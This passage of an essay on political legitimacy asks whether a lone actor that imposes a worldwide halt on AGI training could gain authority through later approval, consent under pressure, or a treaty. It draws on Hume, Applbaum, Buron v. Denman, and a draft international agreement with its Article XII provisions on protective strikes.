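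In Spain, a king stayed in place while the source of his authority changed. General Franco, who had won power in a civil war, chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and Juan Carlos became king in 1975. Three years later, Spaniards voted for a democratic constitution that kept the king but left him little power. From then on his authority came from the constitution, and Franco's choice explained only why he, rather than someone else, was king. The actor might similarly survive as an office under a constitution that other people wrote.

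### Does later approval change the past?

Suppose that in March the actor ordered the weather institute to keep its cluster switched off, and the institute ignored the order. In June a coalition of governments approves everything the actor has done. Whether this makes the institute guilty of disobedience depends on what the governments mean by approval.

They might be forgiving the actor. Forgiving someone means giving up a complaint about a past act, and it creates no new permission. If you forgive a guest for reading your diary, he still doesn't have permission to read more of it. Only the people an act has wronged can forgive it, so the governments could decline to prosecute the actor but could not forgive the actor on the institute's behalf.

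They might instead be adopting the result. Suppose villagers build a footbridge without permission. The council inspects it, finds it sound and takes over the repairs. The council is now in charge of the bridge, but the villagers still built it without permission and cannot charge tolls. Similarly, the coalition could adopt the actor's limit as its own law from June. The institute would then have to obey the coalition, but it would have done nothing wrong in March.

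The governments might go further and declare that the actor had authority all along. This retroactive authorization makes no sense as a claim about what the institute owed in March. A duty to obey is supposed to guide people while they can still act on it. In March nobody could have known whether the institute had this duty, because it would have depended on a meeting that had not yet taken place.

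There is an exception when people agree beforehand that a later vote will settle the matter. A club may let its treasurer spend money in an emergency, as long as the committee approves within a month. But the treasurer's power then comes from club rules that existed before he spent anything, and no such rules covered the actor.

Courts sometimes treat later approval as retroactive. In 1840 Joseph Denman, a British naval officer, landed at Gallinas in West Africa, freed many slaves and burned the buildings where traders had held them. He had no orders to destroy the buildings, but the British government approved afterwards. In *Buron v. Denman* (1848), a Spanish slave trader sued him for the losses. The Court of Exchequer held that the government's approval was equivalent to an order given in advance, so the trader's claim against Denman failed.

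The lawyer's version of retroactive authorization is coherent because it concerns who has to answer for the act now. The British state took responsibility for what Denman did, and he escaped the lawsuit. The approval did not change what he had known on the beach or whether he had been right to burn the buildings, and it did not make him governor of Gallinas. Denman was also the government's officer, and it could have given him the order beforehand. In the running case, nobody could have ordered a worldwide halt on behalf of every country, and the actor was nobody's officer, so even this version fits badly.

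Later approval can still be evidence about the past. If a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who thanks her the next day, the thanks suggest that the surgeon guessed the patient's wishes correctly, but they do not make a reckless operation careful. Approval is also weaker evidence when the person seeking it has influenced it. If an actor had controlled what people could learn about AGI for thirty years, a new generation's gratitude might be a result of that control.

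### Founding a government where none exists

If authority comes from elections, it is unclear how any government could start, because whoever organizes the first election cannot have won one. Applbaum's 2019 book considers Libya, where opponents of the dictator Muammar Gaddafi set up a National Transitional Council in 2011 without a vote.

As Lefkowitz explains, Applbaum concludes that no government can be legitimate from its first day. A legitimate government has to be a "free group agent", a group that can consider reasons, choose and act as one body, without another group dominating it. The procedures that make this possible take time to develop, so a government can at best become legitimate gradually.

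Applbaum thinks outsiders may sometimes start this process by force, a question he had already discussed in his article "Forcing a People to Be Free" (2007). On Lefkowitz's account of the argument, the permission depends on several conditions:

- The people do not yet form a group that can govern itself, or their government systematically fails to consider their reasons, to choose on the basis of them, or to act on what it has chosen.
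- The intervener overrides the group for its own good without treating its individual members like children.
- The intervention addresses what is missing, by helping people to develop shared aims, representatives and ways of making decisions together.

Suppose one resident of a housing cooperative has locked the meeting room, taken the bank card and threatened anyone who complains. An outsider who breaks the lock and helps the other residents hold a meeting has not interfered with the cooperative's decisions, because the residents were not making any together. But she is not entitled to make herself the permanent chair.

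Most people under a worldwide halt live in states that can already make decisions, and some of these states do so quite well. The actor could reply that humanity as a whole has no procedure for deciding whether to build AGI, so laboratories decide for everyone. This is a good reason to help create such a procedure, but merely keeping machines off does not create one. Existing states would also have to take part in any procedure worth having, since most people now act together through them.

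Applbaum offers the actor some help with people who refuse to join. He thinks people can become members of a governing group by consenting, by owing a fair share to a scheme that benefits them, or because they need membership for something they cannot or will not give up. Almost no one will give up survival, so if a worldwide body really were the only protection against AGI, people might belong to it without having consented.

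For the control to become legitimate, the people under it would have to be members who take part in governing, as well as being protected. For democracies, Applbaum thinks this requires an equal vote on who governs, though not a vote on every law. So experts could set the limit on computation if the people living under it could choose and replace whoever appointed the experts. An actor that nobody could dismiss would not meet this standard, however long it ruled.

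The weak point in Applbaum's permission is that the intervener will often judge whether a people can govern itself, and an intervener that wants to stay in control has a reason to mistake disagreement for incapacity. A parliament that has argued about AI for two years without passing a law may be slow or even foolish, but it is considering reasons, so the intervener is not permitted to treat it like the cooperative with the locked meeting room.

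### The man on Hume's ship

Hume's essay also contains the best-known objection to approval after the fact. Locke had argued that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. Hume replied that a peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard.

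Governments that vote on the actor's rule after the halt may be in much the same position. The actor can switch off their data centres. It may have disabled the computers they would have used to do their own monitoring of AI, and they may fear that somebody will finish the rival's AGI if the actor leaves. A yes vote would therefore be very weak evidence that they accept the actor. Applbaum's account makes the problem worse, because the actor dominates any government that obeys it out of fear, and that government is then no longer the free group agent whose approval would count.

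Still, having only bad alternatives does not always spoil consent. A woman with a tumour may have to choose between surgery and death, and we still take her signature on the consent form seriously. The surgeon did not cause the tumour and will not hurt her if she refuses. The danger of AGI is like the tumour, but the actor disarmed the governments itself. Consent would be free enough once the actor had removed its own share of the pressure:

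- Before the vote, it lets harmless projects resume and helps governments to restore their own monitoring.
- It gives control over the rival's machines to a custodian acceptable to both sides, so that a refusal neither releases the AGI nor leaves the actor in charge.
- It offers governments a real alternative, including a halt that somebody else runs.
- It shows its evidence to experts whom the governments choose.
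- It accepts that the approval will lapse after a few years unless they renew it.

The captain has to put into port and let the man ashore. If the man then buys a ticket and comes back aboard, he has consented.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The convention has no similar rule about economic pressure. Lawyers disagree about whether disabling another country's computers counts as force, so a treaty the actor obtained by threatening to disable them might be legally valid but still be poor evidence of consent.

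Someone may object that many respectable governments would fail these conditions. West Germany adopted its constitution in 1949 under Allied occupation. The military governors had to approve the text, and there was no referendum. Hardly anybody now denies its authority, probably because Germans have since elected more than twenty parliaments under it and amended it dozens of times, and could have replaced it. Approval under pressure can therefore be an acceptable beginning if people soon become free to change what they approved.

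### A treaty drafted in advance

Governments could avoid the problem of approval under pressure by agreeing on rules before anyone intervened. For example, the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the actor's limit. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, and any run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. These limits are strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

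An inspection body, the Coalition Technical Body, would track AI chips, monitor training runs and propose changes to the limits. The executive council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the body's head for four years and could dismiss them earlier. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a monitored run would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If a member suspected a secret project elsewhere, it could request an inspection at short notice. The council would have to agree unanimously, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to open the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

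A country that signed would have consented to all this, so the inspectors' authority over it would have a clear source. But it would also have consented to changes it could not foresee, because the council could amend the agreement by itself. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed, and other countries could only make recommendations. A country that disliked an amendment could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large computing clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

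### Article XII

Article XII provides for "Protective Actions", which can include cyber operations and military strikes. Any member state may take one if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

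The action must end without delay when any of these things happens:

- the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased;
- the coalition verifies that the other side has surrendered or destroyed the equipment;
- the state that took the action decides that the threat is over.

The article forbids permanent occupation, annexation, and using the threat as a pretext for changing a government.

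The agreement also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. If the protein consortium secretly trained its harmless model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would therefore count as a superintelligence project. The inspection body could authorize such a run in advance, and a strike against an unauthorized run would still have to be necessary. But a rule that treats harmless projects as dangerous could encourage somebody to strike too soon.

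Suppose a member state carries out a strike under Article XII, and the actor in the running case carries out the same strike on its own. The danger, the evidence and the damage are the same.

| | Member state against another member | Member state against a country that never signed | Lone actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the target accepted the rules? | Yes, by signing | No | No |
| May others retaliate? | Members have promised not to if the strike meets the conditions | Other members have made that promise, but the target has not | Nobody has promised anything |
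| Who reviews the strike? | The executive council, afterwards | The executive council, afterwards | Any court that can reach the actor |
| Who can say that it must stop? | The coalition or the state itself | The coalition or the state itself | Nobody in particular |
| Does it give a right to rule the target? | No | No | No |

Even a country with the agreement's full permission to destroy a data centre would have to go home afterwards.

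The treaty still lets a member strike on its own judgement, without the council's approval, so one government's mistake could start a war. The council reviews the strike later, but it decides by consensus, so it seems the United States or China could block a finding against itself. When there is time, it would be better to require at least two other members to confirm the evidence independently before anyone acts.

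The lone actor could copy some of these rules, such as publishing its reasons and saying when it would stop. But it could not waive other states' right to retaliate, or appoint a reviewer whose decisions those states had agreed to respect.

### Countries that never signed

Article XII allows action against countries outside the agreement, including those that have withdrawn. But under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for states that have not consented to it, although a rule in the treaty may come to bind them if it becomes part of customary law. If Brazil never joined, its laboratories would not break the agreement by training a large model.

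According to the draft, states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and superintelligence might require them to use it early. But Article 51 covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but an attack that might follow from a training run is further off. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so members could not permit one another to use force that it forbids. A strike on Brazil without the Security Council's authorization would be hard to defend in law.

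The coalition would be in the same moral position towards Brazil as the lone actor is towards everyone. It would be justified in stopping a project that was about to kill people, but not in making Brazil accept inspectors or a computing limit. The agreement of many governments would be good evidence that the danger was real, especially if they had judged it independently, but it would not give the coalition authority over Brazil.

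The draft also says that countries outside the agreement may not own large AI clusters. Members could largely achieve this by refusing to sell chips to those countries, which requires no authority over the buyer. That reasoning would not cover seizing chips that Brazil already owned. David Abecassis, who worked on the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition. The description suits the agreement's relations with outsiders, because a defensive coalition may protect its members without claiming to govern anyone else.

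### What governments had done by December 2026

Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 that refers readers to the earlier paper for the articles, so the November 2025 text seems to be current. No government appears to have proposed signing it.

The United States and China had taken smaller steps. They had agreed to hold their dialogue on superintelligence, and in September they discussed a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The warning system was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and that President Trump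 said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

MIRI suggests reaching the full agreement in stages, because it does not expect governments to sign it all at once. The first stage is a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after these steps, which they had barely begun.

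Some legislators wanted to go faster, and in September members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had written safety rules. The actor in the running case chose the same threshold. Both versions were still in committee. Passing the bill would give American companies a duty to respect that threshold, which the actor's announcement could never have done.

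A halt might make governments much readier to sign a treaty like the MIRI draft. This would quickly put a legitimate body in charge, but frightened governments would have as little real choice about signing as Hume's passenger had about staying on the ship. The draft has no end date, although it provides for a review conference every three years. After a halt, it would be fairer to let each country's membership lapse at the first conference unless it renewed, since by then the country could have its own monitoring back. A country that left would still have a duty not to build an AGI that might kill everyone, because that duty doesn't come from the treaty.
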